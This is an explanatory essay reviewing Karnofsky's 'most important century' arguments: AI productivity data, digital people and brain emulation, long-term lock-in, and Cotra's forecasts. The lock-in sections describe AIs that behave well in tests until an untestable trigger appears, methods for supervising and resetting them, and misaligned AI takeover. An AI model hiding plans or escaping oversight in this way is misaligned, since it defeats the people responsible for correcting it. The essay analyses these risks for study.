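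Markets could still be wrong. An investor who expected explosive growth could borrow for 30 years at today's rates, but might wait a long time before anyone else agreed, which limits how quickly better-informed investors can move prices. But investors do not seem to be ignoring AI. Federal Reserve economists (2026) wrote in July that financial markets have responded strongly to news about AI, while data on output and jobs show limited signs of a broad transformation.

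### Nordhaus's tests and the latest data

If an explosion were already starting, economic statistics ought to show it. William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on climate economics, looked for the signs in Nordhaus (2015), *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* His "singularity" is the point at which growth speeds up sharply because computers and other capital can replace workers more and more easily. He derived six predictions from his model and checked them against US data:

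- Productivity growth should be speeding up. It was slowing down.
- The share of income that goes to owners of capital should be rising toward 100%. It was rising, but slowly.
- Machines, buildings and software should be getting cheaper relative to wages at an accelerating rate. They weren't.
- The amount of capital should be rising rapidly relative to output. It wasn't.
- Computers and software should make up a growing share of all capital. They did.
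- Wages should be growing faster and faster. They weren't.

In *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson notes that even the two successful predictions in Nordhaus's paper imply that growth won't pass 20% a year for a century or more. He adds that Nordhaus's model requires an elasticity of substitution between labor and capital above 1, while the best estimates were below 1.

Recent data would probably give a similar result, though the data center boom must have strengthened the fifth sign. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve Board find that investment in data centers has climbed sharply. The prices of some of the equipment, such as memory chips, have also climbed sharply, which is the opposite of the third prediction, at least for now. They find that productivity growth has risen in recent years, but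 think this mostly began before generative AI spread. They expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually.

Economists disagree about whether those effects have begun. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Alex Imas had thought that gains measured in individual workplaces weren't yet visible in national figures, but he changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the data. Luck, in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, doubts that there is much of a gain to explain. He cites a San Francisco Fed measure of total factor productivity that removes the effect of businesses working their existing staff and equipment harder, which grew by just 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Figures for a single year are noisy and often revised, but growth of 0.07% is no sign of acceleration.

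The gains may be small partly because most companies barely use AI. In November 2025, 18% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used it, and by July 2026 the figure was 22% on the same question. If it kept rising by half a point a month, half of firms would use AI by early 2031. This is only a rough guide, because new technologies often spread faster after a slow start.

Workers are ahead of their employers in adopting AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of people used generative AI for work in November 2025. Estimates depend a lot on whom a survey asks and how. An April 2026 Federal Reserve note cites a review of 16 surveys from mid-2024, which estimated AI use at work at anywhere from about 5% to 40%.

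*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US executives and found that many firms had adopted AI but few used it deeply. The executives believed AI had made their companies more productive, but the measured gains were smaller than they believed.

Slow adoption supports the economists who expect AI to follow the pattern of electricity and computers. It is weaker evidence against an explosion that starts in AI research, because the companies that would have to automate their research first are already among the heaviest users of AI. A handful of firms could go from partly to fully automated research without changing the Census figure.

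## Digital people

In the world that automated research creates, Karnofsky expects many inhabitants to be digital people, conscious persons who exist as software. The easiest kind to imagine is a computer simulation of a particular person in a virtual environment, who reacts to virtual weather or a virtual inbox just as the original would. In Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, Karnofsky begins with a 1990s video game that imitates how the football player Jerry Rice runs, catches and drops the ball. He asks readers to imagine designers improving the imitation until the simulated Rice gives interviews, jokes with his children and files his taxes exactly as the real one would. Karnofsky thinks the simulated Rice would then have a mind that works like the real one's.

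Copying a brain into software is also called mind uploading, or whole brain emulation, but digital people needn't be copies of anyone. Karnofsky uses the term for any digital being that has moral value and human rights and can deal with its surroundings at least as skillfully as people do today. A company could hire one to answer email, join video calls or steer a robot.

### Life as software

In Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, Karnofsky works out what would follow if people had the properties of software. Copying digital people would set off the same growth loop as the Duplicator. They could also run faster than humans, perhaps by thousands or millions of times, or slower to save money. A company with several teams on one project could speed up whichever team was behind.

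A digital person could make hundreds of temporary copies to try different ways of solving a problem, then keep and copy the most successful one. The others could retire to a pleasant virtual life, running very slowly so that they need little computing power. Karnofsky thinks the prospect of this retirement could make some people comfortable with copying themselves for a single task.

Karnofsky expects copying to transform the study of human beings too. Today, someone who wants to know whether meditation helps has to compare different people or run an expensive trial that will probably have an ambiguous result. A digital person could make a copy that meditates for several years at high speed, then see how it turned out. Researchers could pay New Yorkers to make copies that move to Chicago, and any copy that regretted the move could choose to replace itself with another copy of the one who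 stayed. People could also test their own prejudice by having copies hear the same argument from speakers of different races or sexes. All this assumes that the copies agree to take part, and he says there could be enormous abuse if nobody enforced consent.

Whoever controls a digital person's environment controls everything that person experiences. Used well, this control could end hunger, disease and violence, because the software could be written never to simulate a punch or a cancer. But if the owner of a server could run whatever they liked on it, they could force copies of people to work, or torture them. An environment could even be programmed to reset whenever its rulers were about to lose power.

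Digital people could live anywhere computers can run, and the galaxy has plenty of metal, energy and room for computers. Settling the galaxy would therefore be much easier for them than for humans with bodies.

PASTA could cause an economic explosion without digital people. Karnofsky expects AI to come first and then speed up neuroscience enough to make digital people possible, so they would mostly be a result of the explosion. They make it easier to picture a world that humans as we know them no longer run, since digital people would soon outnumber us and would probably decide how we live. Their welfare would also count, whereas a galaxy full of unconscious machines might contain nobody for whom life could go well or badly.

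Karnofsky thinks any technology that could duplicate human minds and give extreme control over their experiences would have similar effects to digital people.

### The Age of Em

Much of the essay draws on Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), which tries to predict in detail how a society of brain emulations, or "ems," would work. Its central economic claim is that competition between copies would push wages down toward the cost of running them. Suppose an em lawyer costs $5 an hour to run and clients pay $100 an hour for her time. Making another copy of her is profitable until there are so many copies that clients pay little more than $5. Human wages can stay far above subsistence because a new worker takes about 20 years to raise. An em economy would return to the condition Malthus described, in which population growth keeps wages near subsistence, but the limiting resource would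 be computers instead of land.

Karnofsky takes several details from Hanson, including the retirement of temporary copies. But he finds Hanson's book too specific in many places, and he says in the introduction to his Cold Takes essay that he doesn't expect a real world of digital people to be much like the one it describes.

His FAQ describes a gentler world that depends on "prescient regulation." In that world, nobody may create a digital person without paying in advance for a long server contract, perhaps lasting until 100 years after the original person's birth. By Hanson's reasoning, this rule would raise the minimum that wages could fall to, because each copy would cost more to make. But it wouldn't stop wages from falling to that minimum, and a country without the rule could offer cheaper workers.

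### Digital minds with stronger claims than ours

Karnofsky thinks we should care about digital people as much as biological humans. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that some digital minds could have stronger claims than ours to resources and influence. If digital minds needed few resources to run, the resources that support one human could support a great many of them. A single digital mind might also benefit much more than a human could from the same resources, for example by living through 1,000 years of experience in one calendar year. Mogensen summarizes their point in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* as the possibility of "superhuman capacities for well-being and ill-being."

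Shulman and Bostrom think that ignoring digital minds could be a moral catastrophe, and that giving them everything they seem to be owed could be a disaster for humans. Treating everyone equally wouldn't avoid the problem, because if each copy had a vote, whoever could afford the most copies could win elections.

### Whether they would be conscious

These moral claims depend on digital people having experiences. Karnofsky argues that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a human would be conscious for the same reasons that humans are.

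In one thought experiment, someone replaces one of Karnofsky's neurons with an electronic device that receives and sends exactly the same signals, so his behavior doesn't change. The other neurons are then replaced one at a time until his whole brain is electronic. If his experience had faded, he could have noticed and said so, but by assumption nothing he says has changed. David Chalmers, the philosopher who devised the thought experiment, calls it the fading qualia argument. Qualia are the ways experiences feel. Long (2022) sets out the argument in *Digital people* as a proof by contradiction. If the electronic Karnofsky isn't conscious, his consciousness must have disappeared while he went on describing vivid experiences, which seems absurd.

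The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, whom Long quotes, denies that anyone could carry out the replacement. Besides sending signals to one another, neurons take part in the spread of small molecules through the brain, and they respond to blood flow and to changes in which of their genes are active. A device that only handled signals would gradually change how the person behaved, so the thought experiment's main assumption would be false. Godfrey-Smith would accept another material that did everything neurons do, but he doesn't think silicon can.

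Mogensen doubts the argument for a different reason. He assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries and that conscious brain activity works as a whole, not neuron by neuron. If so, the replacement might include stages where it is indeterminate whether the person is conscious, but none where a clearly conscious person is badly mistaken about their own experience.

Karnofsky's second argument is that a digital copy of him would insist it was conscious, and would reach that conclusion by the same reasoning, from the same facts, as he does. He asks what rational basis he could have for thinking the copy is wrong. Long finds this argument more convincing because it applies to a simulation that includes molecules and blood flow as well as neurons. Godfrey-Smith agrees that such a simulation is possible in principle.

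One difficulty is that a perfect simulation of Karnofsky would claim to be conscious whether or not it was. He replies that consciousness must be what causes people to say they are conscious, and that this cause is a pattern of information processing that a computer could share. Someone who thinks minds depend on biology can reply that the computer would only represent the cause, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Karnofsky's argument makes it awkward to trust one's own reports of consciousness while dismissing the copy's, but it doesn't prove that the pattern alone is enough for consciousness.

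An argument quoted in *Only what is alive can be conscious* would rule out digital people altogether. Living things have to resist decay continuously, so their activity is tied to physical time, whereas the steps of an algorithm can take any amount of time. This property would make digital people so useful because they could be sped up, slowed down and paused, but if the argument is right, it would also prevent them from being conscious.

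To support his view, Karnofsky cites a survey in which 56.5% of philosophers accepted physicalism, the view that everything is physical. He expects the vast majority of these physicalists to agree that detailed simulations of humans would be conscious because, as he understands it, few philosophers think consciousness requires biology. But physicalism doesn't settle this, because consciousness could be physical and still need a particular kind of matter. According to the 2026 draft *AI and Consciousness*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith, Ned Block and John Searle all think AI consciousness is far off, if it is possible at all. They are too prominent for their view to be called fringe, though not all of their doubts about AI in general apply to a detailed copy of a brain.

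Much of Karnofsky's case would survive if he were wrong that digital people would be conscious. Unconscious digital people would be just as productive, and experiments on them would still show how humans behave. They would believe they were conscious, because the people they copy do, and would presumably demand rights. Karnofsky expects them to still determine the future of the galaxy, including how biological humans live, though he accepts that the stakes would be lower if their own lives didn't matter. The claim that humans will stop being the main force in world events therefore doesn't depend on digital people being conscious, but much of the value or horror of a populated galaxy does.

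### How close brain emulation is

In 2021 Karnofsky said that digital people were certainly not possible yet, but that he knew of no reason to think they never would be. He said that creating them would require understanding what the brain does in enough detail, writing software to simulate it, running the software, and providing a virtual body and surroundings. He guessed that understanding the brain would be the hard part and that existing computers might already be powerful enough to run the software.

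*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) counts a model as an emulation only if it reproduces what happens inside a brain as well as the resulting behavior. The report concludes that a shortage of biological data is holding the field back more than a shortage of computing power. Researchers need a map of which neurons connect to which, and recordings of the neurons' activity.

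| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | What researchers have simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | About ten complete maps | Basic behaviors in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete brains of both sexes | Brain activity during feeding and grooming |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | Particular circuits and reflexes |
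| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimeter, 0.2% of the brain | Parts of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimeter, 0.00007% of the brain | Simplified neurons with estimated wiring |

Even the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose wiring scientists first mapped in 1986, still has no convincing emulation. No one has recorded more than about half of its neurons at once, and up to half of the connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

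The most advanced brain simulations are easy to overrate. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 fruit fly model that used the real wiring of all 140,000 neurons. When researchers sent it simulated sugar signals, its activity roughly matched recordings from real flies. But they had silenced most of the brain so that it wouldn't interfere, and the model couldn't fly or learn. In the same year, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs, the chips that also run AI. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron five to ten times fewer connections than a real one has. The model took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity.

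Mapping brains is quickly getting cheaper. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for the images and $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing of neurons. According to Schons, a new AI tool from Google cuts the human correction about 80-fold, which would bring that second cost down to $90–260 million. He puts the cost of a first mouse map at $100 million in one place and in the "low hundreds of millions" in another. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) reports that the cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,000 in 1986 and could be near $1 by 2030. At $1 per neuron, a human map would still cost $86 billion.

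Schons suggests that a working emulation of a mouse brain could cost about $1 billion in the 2030s, and one of a human brain tens of billions by the late 2040s. He says costs could be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which would push a human emulation as late as the end of the century. His dates also assume that someone first succeeds with a brain of under a million neurons. Muir (2026), in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, reports a similar outlook from the Allen Institute, with emulation of a small animal in the next several years and of a human perhaps within our lifetime. This isn't independent support, because Anton Arkhipov, the institute's scientist on this subject, co-wrote the 2025 report with Schons.

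Schons expects the first human emulation to combine data from many brains, so it wouldn't be a copy of anyone in particular. Copying a specific person would also require reading their memories from a preserved brain. Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, describes a still-unclaimed $100,000 prize for the first demonstration of decoding a non-trivial memory this way. An emulation would also have to learn, but most current brain models keep their connections fixed, so they can't form new memories.

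Karnofsky's claim that digital people could come within decades relies on AI speeding up the work needed to create them. Schons doubts that AI would help enough, because the work has dozens of steps that must happen in order, and many can go only as fast as the chemistry allows. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay with many rough estimates made using an AI model, is more optimistic. It estimates that the first human emulation would come about six months at best after AI that can match humans at most work, and more realistically over a year after. Even a ten-year delay would not undermine Karnofsky's argument about this century if such AI arrives by 2060.

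### AI agents in the role of digital people

Running an emulation may be harder than Karnofsky supposed. He started from Joe Carlsmith's best guess that matching what a brain does takes 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second, and noted that a $10,000 computer could already do a tenth of that. But the 2026 essay estimates that simulating the brain's biology takes 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup>, or 14,000 times as many, though shortcuts could reduce this to between 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup>. The chips would also need enough memory to store the state of every connection. On these estimates, one emulation would occupy about 20,000 GPUs, cost $40,000 an hour, and run at most about five times faster than a human. All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations.

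Karnofsky's economic argument is in tension with his answer on consciousness. The more biological detail a simulation includes, the stronger the case that it is conscious, but the more it costs to run. A million cheap, fast copies would have to be much simpler than the simulation Godfrey-Smith accepts as possible. Karnofsky did expect the first digital people to be very expensive, and prices would fall. To compete with a professional who earns $200 an hour, an emulation running at human speed would have to become 200 times cheaper, which would take about 15 years if the cost of computing halved every two years.

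By the time brain simulation is possible, simulated people would also have to compete with AI. Long argued in 2022 that AI advanced enough to make brain simulation possible could also answer the phone, and would do most paid work more efficiently than a simulated person. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Digital people would be an even bigger deal* suggested that fairly narrow AI might take over many of the areas where digital people would excel. The 2026 essay estimates that the chips for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

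Agents built from language models already do on a small scale much of what Karnofsky imagined for temporary copies. A company can start many copies of one agent, have them try different solutions, keep the best and shut down the rest. Anthropic uses such agents in its own research. But people still direct or supervise them, and most American firms don't use AI at all. So agents have become the copyable workers that digital people were supposed to be, but they haven't yet replaced the human workforce. Hanson's wage argument applies to agents too, because a company can keep adding copies until the work pays no more than the chips cost.

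AI agents don't do everything that digital people would. Running an agent a thousand times shows how that agent behaves, which is a poor substitute for experiments on copies of real people. The moral status of agents is also harder to judge. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style but would probably invent an answer about a childhood memory that the diary left out. An emulation of the writer would remember it or know that it didn't. Karnofsky's second argument that digital people would be conscious applies only to a copy that reasons as the original does, so it doesn't cover an agent that learned from human writing to say it is conscious.

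In a footnote to the FAQ, Karnofsky imagined highly capable AIs with no consciousness alongside conscious digital beings with few skills. He said most of his claims would still apply if readers thought of the two as teams. That works for his claims about productivity and settling space, but less well for his claim that digital people would become the dominant political and military force. The AIs would have that power, and the beings whose welfare counts would depend on them.

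## Whether this century's outcome could become permanent

Karnofsky's claim about the galaxy depends on lock-in, a state in which a civilization's values or rulers stay stable for an extremely long time. If digital people or AIs take over from humans this century but their civilization keeps changing unpredictably, people alive now would have little influence on what the galaxy is like a million years later. For example, if the effect of today's choices halved every 500 years, less than a millionth of it would remain after 10,000 years.

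### How rulers could stay in power

In a Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky imagines a community of digital people whose government turns authoritarian. Its leader rewrites the software of their virtual world, or sends robots to alter the server, so that certain things, such as who is in charge, can never change. If anyone is about to change them, the software blocks the action or returns the whole environment to an earlier state. The leader doesn't age, and the environment doesn't wear out. Outsiders could still hack or destroy the server, but after a long period of expansion into space, the server might be light-years from anyone who wanted to.

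The same software could also prevent any dictator from ever taking power. In Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Intro)*, Karnofsky calls communities that reset themselves "a disturbing thought" but says they could permanently protect human rights.

In November 2021 Karnofsky admitted that this part of the series was "pretty hand-wavy." No technical report supported it, only informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Yet he had estimated at least a 50% chance that a stable, galaxy-wide civilization would be possible once humans were displaced.

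Karnofsky then looked at why past rulers failed to keep things as they were. They died, new generations replaced their supporters, they couldn't watch everyone, and droughts or shortages upset their plans. He thinks advanced technology could greatly weaken all of these obstacles. Most governments today also want to improve their societies rather than freeze them, but he expects that wish to fade as there is less left to improve.

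He also thinks lock-in becomes more likely over time, because an open society has to keep avoiding it while a society that chooses it may only have to choose once. If the chance of a permanent lock-in were one in 10,000 each year, the cumulative chance would be 63% after 10,000 years and nearly 100% after 100,000. But it would be only about 1% after the first century, so the argument better supports lock-in happening eventually than soon. Karnofsky replies that digital people could run much faster than we do. At 1,000 times human speed, they would live through 10,000 years in a decade.

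Competition between societies is the one source of change that he doesn't expect technology to remove. Even a government with total control at home can lose a war.

Hanson (2021) had already made this point in *Will tech help totalitarians?*. Governments fall when enough people with military power coordinate against them, so totalitarian rulers control schools and news and hide spies among the population. In the full post on Overcoming Bias, he grants that whoever runs the computers could read the surface of digital minds. He thinks this would add little to hearing everything people say, because rebels could speak indirectly and enforcers might be lazy, corrupt or rebellious themselves. He worries more about a world government, which he thinks would be easier to form if most digital people lived in one or a few big cities.

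In the comments on Overcoming Bias, Hanson told Karnofsky that lock-in needs either a government over the entire civilization or places so easy to defend that a local government can hold out forever. He said that resetting virtual worlds was irrelevant unless Karnofsky could show that one of these was likely. Karnofsky replied that several weaker conditions might be enough together, such as a modest advantage for defenders, a small number of regimes, and values that are easy to enforce. For example, a regime could reset its citizens' minds but keep the results of their research, and so fall less far behind its rivals.

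Hanson seems right that the software matters only if outsiders can't interfere. In his later post, Karnofsky suggests three ways the outside threat could disappear. The first developer of PASTA might gain a lead equivalent to several centuries, the major powers might divide up the galaxy by treaty, or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack. He doesn't say how likely any of these is.

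### Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) provides the detailed argument that the series lacked. It isn't independent support, since Riedel wrote the notes that Karnofsky cited and Karnofsky credits Shulman with helping to shape his views. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It mainly examines whether lock-in would be feasible with such AI, not whether it will happen.

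An institution would first have to preserve its values exactly. Writing does this badly because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, about a dilemma created by new technology. But an institution could store and consult whole minds, such as emulations of its founders or an AI that has spent a long time learning what the founders meant.

Computers can prevent the stored minds from degrading by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ from the rest. Suppose ten sites each have a 1% chance of losing their copy in a given year, and the institution replaces lost copies annually. The chance of losing all ten in one year is one in $10^{20}$, which adds up to about one in 100 billion over a billion years. This assumes that the losses are independent. If a war had a one in a million chance each year of destroying every site at once, the values would survive for only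 about a million years on average.

The institution would also need enforcers who act on its values. Past rulers relied on soldiers and officials who had their own interests, but AGI could do those jobs. This would require AIs that reliably pursue the institution's goals, and nobody knows how to build those yet. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would find it easier to build them than today's AI companies do. Such an institution could settle for human-level AI, ban rival systems, and check its own systems with slow and expensive methods.

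Even a loyal AI might change as it learned about the world. The institution could put each difficult decision to fresh copies of the original AI, brief them differently, and compare their answers. It could also have supervisors with less exposure to new ideas check the AIs that had learned more, and frequently reset those AIs to a tested state.

But tests could miss an AI that behaves well until it sees something the testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor. The institution would therefore have to supervise the AI closely in unfamiliar situations, or understand its internal computations well enough to spot a hidden plan.

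If these measures were not enough, the institution could forbid research in philosophy, or even stop technological progress. But a civilization that stopped progress too early might never leave Earth, where complex life has only one or two billion years left. So stopping progress, the safest way to prevent change, could rule out the galaxy-wide civilization in Karnofsky's claim.

Finally, the institution must face no serious competitor. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already dominates the world militarily and economically, perhaps because most of the major powers agreed to create it. It could then watch everyone if it had to. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so having an AI watch one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year. Computing prices have fallen 6-fold to 300-fold per decade, and a similar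 decline would cut that to between $300 and $15,000 in ten years. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it kept people from building weapons of mass destruction or escaping into space to start a rival civilization.

AIs could make a civilization less vulnerable to natural disasters. Finnveden and colleagues cite Toby Ord's estimate that the existential risk from such disasters is about one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a civilization would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years and practically none of lasting a billion. But the main worldwide danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes is dust that blocks the sun for years, and AIs could run on nuclear power until it cleared.

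They are less sure about preventing drift than about storing values or suppressing rivals. They are especially confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, where it could stagnate. Leaving aside alien civilizations, they think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years.

### MacAskill on path-dependence

William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) warned about "value lock-in." In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson complains that the book conflates different things under that term. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill turned to a looser idea. He looks for events that could easily have gone differently, have effects lasting a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and change how good we should expect the future to be. For example, if the United States or China came to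 dominate the world, which of them did could still matter even if its government later changed many times.

He describes seven mechanisms:

- AGI-based institutions could enforce a constitution, and reload the original AI whenever they needed to check what it meant.
- Immortal rulers could keep power forever. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.
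- Parents and governments could choose the values of the next generation. A dictator wouldn't need surveillance if every citizen came into existence already loyal.
- People could edit their own minds, so a zealot could make it impossible for himself ever to lose his faith.
- Once people had invented everything important, new technology would stop upsetting the existing order.
- If a few people or one country held most of the world's power, nobody could force them to change.
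- If star systems were easy to defend, whoever got them first could keep them. MacAskill thinks sending small spacecraft to every star in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, might take only minutes or hours of the sun's output.

He gives no separate odds for the mechanisms. Overall, he estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. If the future were equally likely to be good or bad, for example, a fall of a third would mean that by 2100 a well-informed person could typically say which it will be with 79% confidence instead of 50%. That would be an extraordinary amount for one century to settle, but most of the uncertainty would remain.

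Rulers might not need any of this technology at first. MacAskill imagines a world government that can hold power for 10 years, uses them to secure the next 20, uses those to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity." The government would reach a billion years in only 27 steps, but with a 95% chance of success at each step, it would have only a 25% chance of completing them all. To last, it would have to secure its power more reliably as well as for longer periods.

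### Conflict, competition and distance

The copies of Stalin that MacAskill imagines might not get along. Finnveden and colleagues point out that human goals are partly selfish, so each copy of a person would want its own happiness and might fight the others for it. Stalin purged his own party, and a copy of him would have good reason to fear another copy. An AI built to serve a constitution avoids this problem only if its makers succeed in giving it goals that don't refer to itself.

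Competition could also make the future predictable. Karnofsky imagines a galaxy that fills up with whichever beings are the most aggressive and hardworking. If every starting point leads there, the result is permanent, but it doesn't depend on what anyone does this century. He replies that if people could still prevent such a future, the chance to do so might make this the most important century. That reply works only if someone could stop the competition, which brings back the question of who would have that power.

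Conversely, a similar difficulty arises if all civilizations that think long enough about morality end up with much the same values. Finnveden and colleagues accept that different starting values could then stay different only where an institution refused to reflect.

Distance makes central control impossible, since a message takes tens of thousands of years to cross the Milky Way. Each settlement would have to preserve the values by itself. With 100 billion star systems, even a one in a billion chance of failure at each would leave about 100 that had changed. If stars are easy to defend, these changes would stay local, but otherwise the new values could spread. Alien civilizations could also be a threat, though the models that Finnveden and colleagues cite put the first sighting billions of years away.

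### Regimes and religions that aimed to last

No regime that aimed at permanence has achieved it. Finnveden and colleagues discuss why states have fallen or changed, and think each cause could disappear:

| Cause of change | Example | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | One dominant power, or territory that is always easy to defend |
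| Aging and death | Changes of leader in the Soviet Union and China | Rulers who don't age, or AI successors with the same values |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | No important inventions left, or a regime strong enough to survive them |
| Rebellion | Coups by soldiers or officials | AI enforcers that stay loyal |

They use these cases to argue that past failures are weak evidence about a world with AGI. This is fair, but it means that history offers no positive evidence for lock-in either, and a regime would have to remove all four causes at once. Removing aging alone might not help much. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without aging.

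Religions have often outlasted governments. A Happier World's *What is value lock-in?* traces Confucianism to a period of conflict and competing philosophies in ancient China, and Confucianism is still influential more than two thousand years later. MacAskill's book compares such periods to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls this picture of early flexibility followed by rigidity contentious.

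History suggests that destroying a belief permanently is easier than keeping one dominant. MacAskill describes how Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Yet less than two centuries later, the Catholic Church lost much of Europe to Protestantism.

### Three different kinds of permanence

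Misaligned AI could cause a permanent loss with less stability than other scenarios require, because humans might never regain control even if the AIs fought one another and constantly changed their values. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if people fail to align the AIs meant to enforce a lasting order, the likely result is rule by AI rather than a return to ordinary history. But MacAskill notes that calling this bad for the very long run assumes that an AI civilization would be worse than a human one. Anyone who assumes this can't also claim that nobody can predict how good different civilizations will be.

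Preventing an AI takeover is the clearest opportunity people now have to influence how this century turns out, because they are building the AIs and can study how to make them safe before the AIs become powerful enough to take over. This research would make little difference if the problem turned out to be either easy or impossible.

A human regime could become permanent only if almost everything went right for its rulers, including solving the alignment problem. Research that keeps AI under human control would therefore also give a would-be dictator something he needs. MacAskill fears that the people most likely to seize such power are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic.

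Stopping one person or group from controlling a country's AI is a more familiar political task. It would be worth doing even if the resulting dictatorship lasted only 30 years. If MacAskill is right about escape velocity, it might also be the last chance to prevent a much longer one.

A good and stable society is harder to plan for. Finnveden and colleagues suggest fixing everything except the ways people may change their minds, such as voting or moral reflection. MacAskill, quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), would rather remove the risk of lock-in than lock in better values. But removing that risk permanently would itself require a lasting arrangement. Some of the most effective methods of keeping a society stable, such as constantly resetting and testing minds, might also be monstrous if the minds were conscious, so a decent society would have fewer methods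 available than a cruel one.

People could also choose what Toby Ord calls a "desired dystopia," a world that its inhabitants want although it falls far short of what they could have had (*What is lock-in?*). In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill offers concrete ideas for improving the long-run future but cautions that nobody has vetted them deeply.

His most hopeful example is the American founders, whose liberal values have survived for about 250 years in modified form. If the United States develops superintelligent AI first and builds those values into the institutions that follow, he thinks the founders might have shaped the very long run. They would have done so without foreseeing AI, and with the luck that their country became powerful.

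## The 2021 forecasts of transformative AI and how they aged

Transformative AI could make this century special through its effects on growth, minds and political power, but only if it arrives before the century ends. In his 2021 series, collected on Cold Takes, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100.

On these figures, if the chance of transformative AI by 2036 is exactly 10% and it hasn't arrived by then, the chance that it arrives between 2036 and 2060 is 40/90, or about 44%. If it hasn't arrived by 2060 either, the chance for the rest of the century is one in three. That works out to about 0.7% a year until 2036, 2.4% a year until 2060, and 1% a year after that. So Karnofsky thought transformative AI was most likely to arrive around the middle of the century, and a long wait would make him more doubtful.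 But he said "more than" 10%, and if the chance by 2036 were 20%, the 44% would fall to 38%.

### Biological anchors

Most of the forecast comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report. Developers train a modern AI system by starting with a random neural network, having it guess at a huge number of examples, and adjusting it slightly each time. Researchers count the computation this takes in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and then the year a developer could afford it.

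Cotra reasoned that brains show some amount of computation must be enough for transformative AI, though nobody knew how much. Deciding what counts as a brain's training is difficult, but one option is a single childhood. If a brain does 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, it does about 10<sup>24</sup> in 32 years, which is about a billion seconds. Cotra's estimate was higher because she thought the algorithms of 2020 were much less efficient than a brain. Epoch AI's 2022 guide to her report gives her median for this "lifetime anchor" as 10<sup>28</sup> operations. She gave the anchor little weight, partly because it implied that AI trained with about as much computation as AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft*, might already have been transformative.

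Training could also include all of evolution since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10<sup>21</sup> of our ancestors were alive at any one time, and that the average one did as much computing as a nematode worm. That gives about 10<sup>41</sup> operations, ten trillion times as many as the lifetime anchor.

The anchors that get most of the weight start from a neural network with about as much processing power as a brain. Researchers had a rough idea of how many examples a network of a given size needs, but not of how long each example has to be. When a network labels a photo, its answer can be checked at once. A network learning to run a company might have to act for months before anyone could tell whether it was improving. Cotra calls the required length of each example the effective horizon length and measures it in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the time the model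 takes to process as much data as a person does in a second.

| Anchor | What training has to match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% |
| Genome | Brain's processing power, one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
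| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% |
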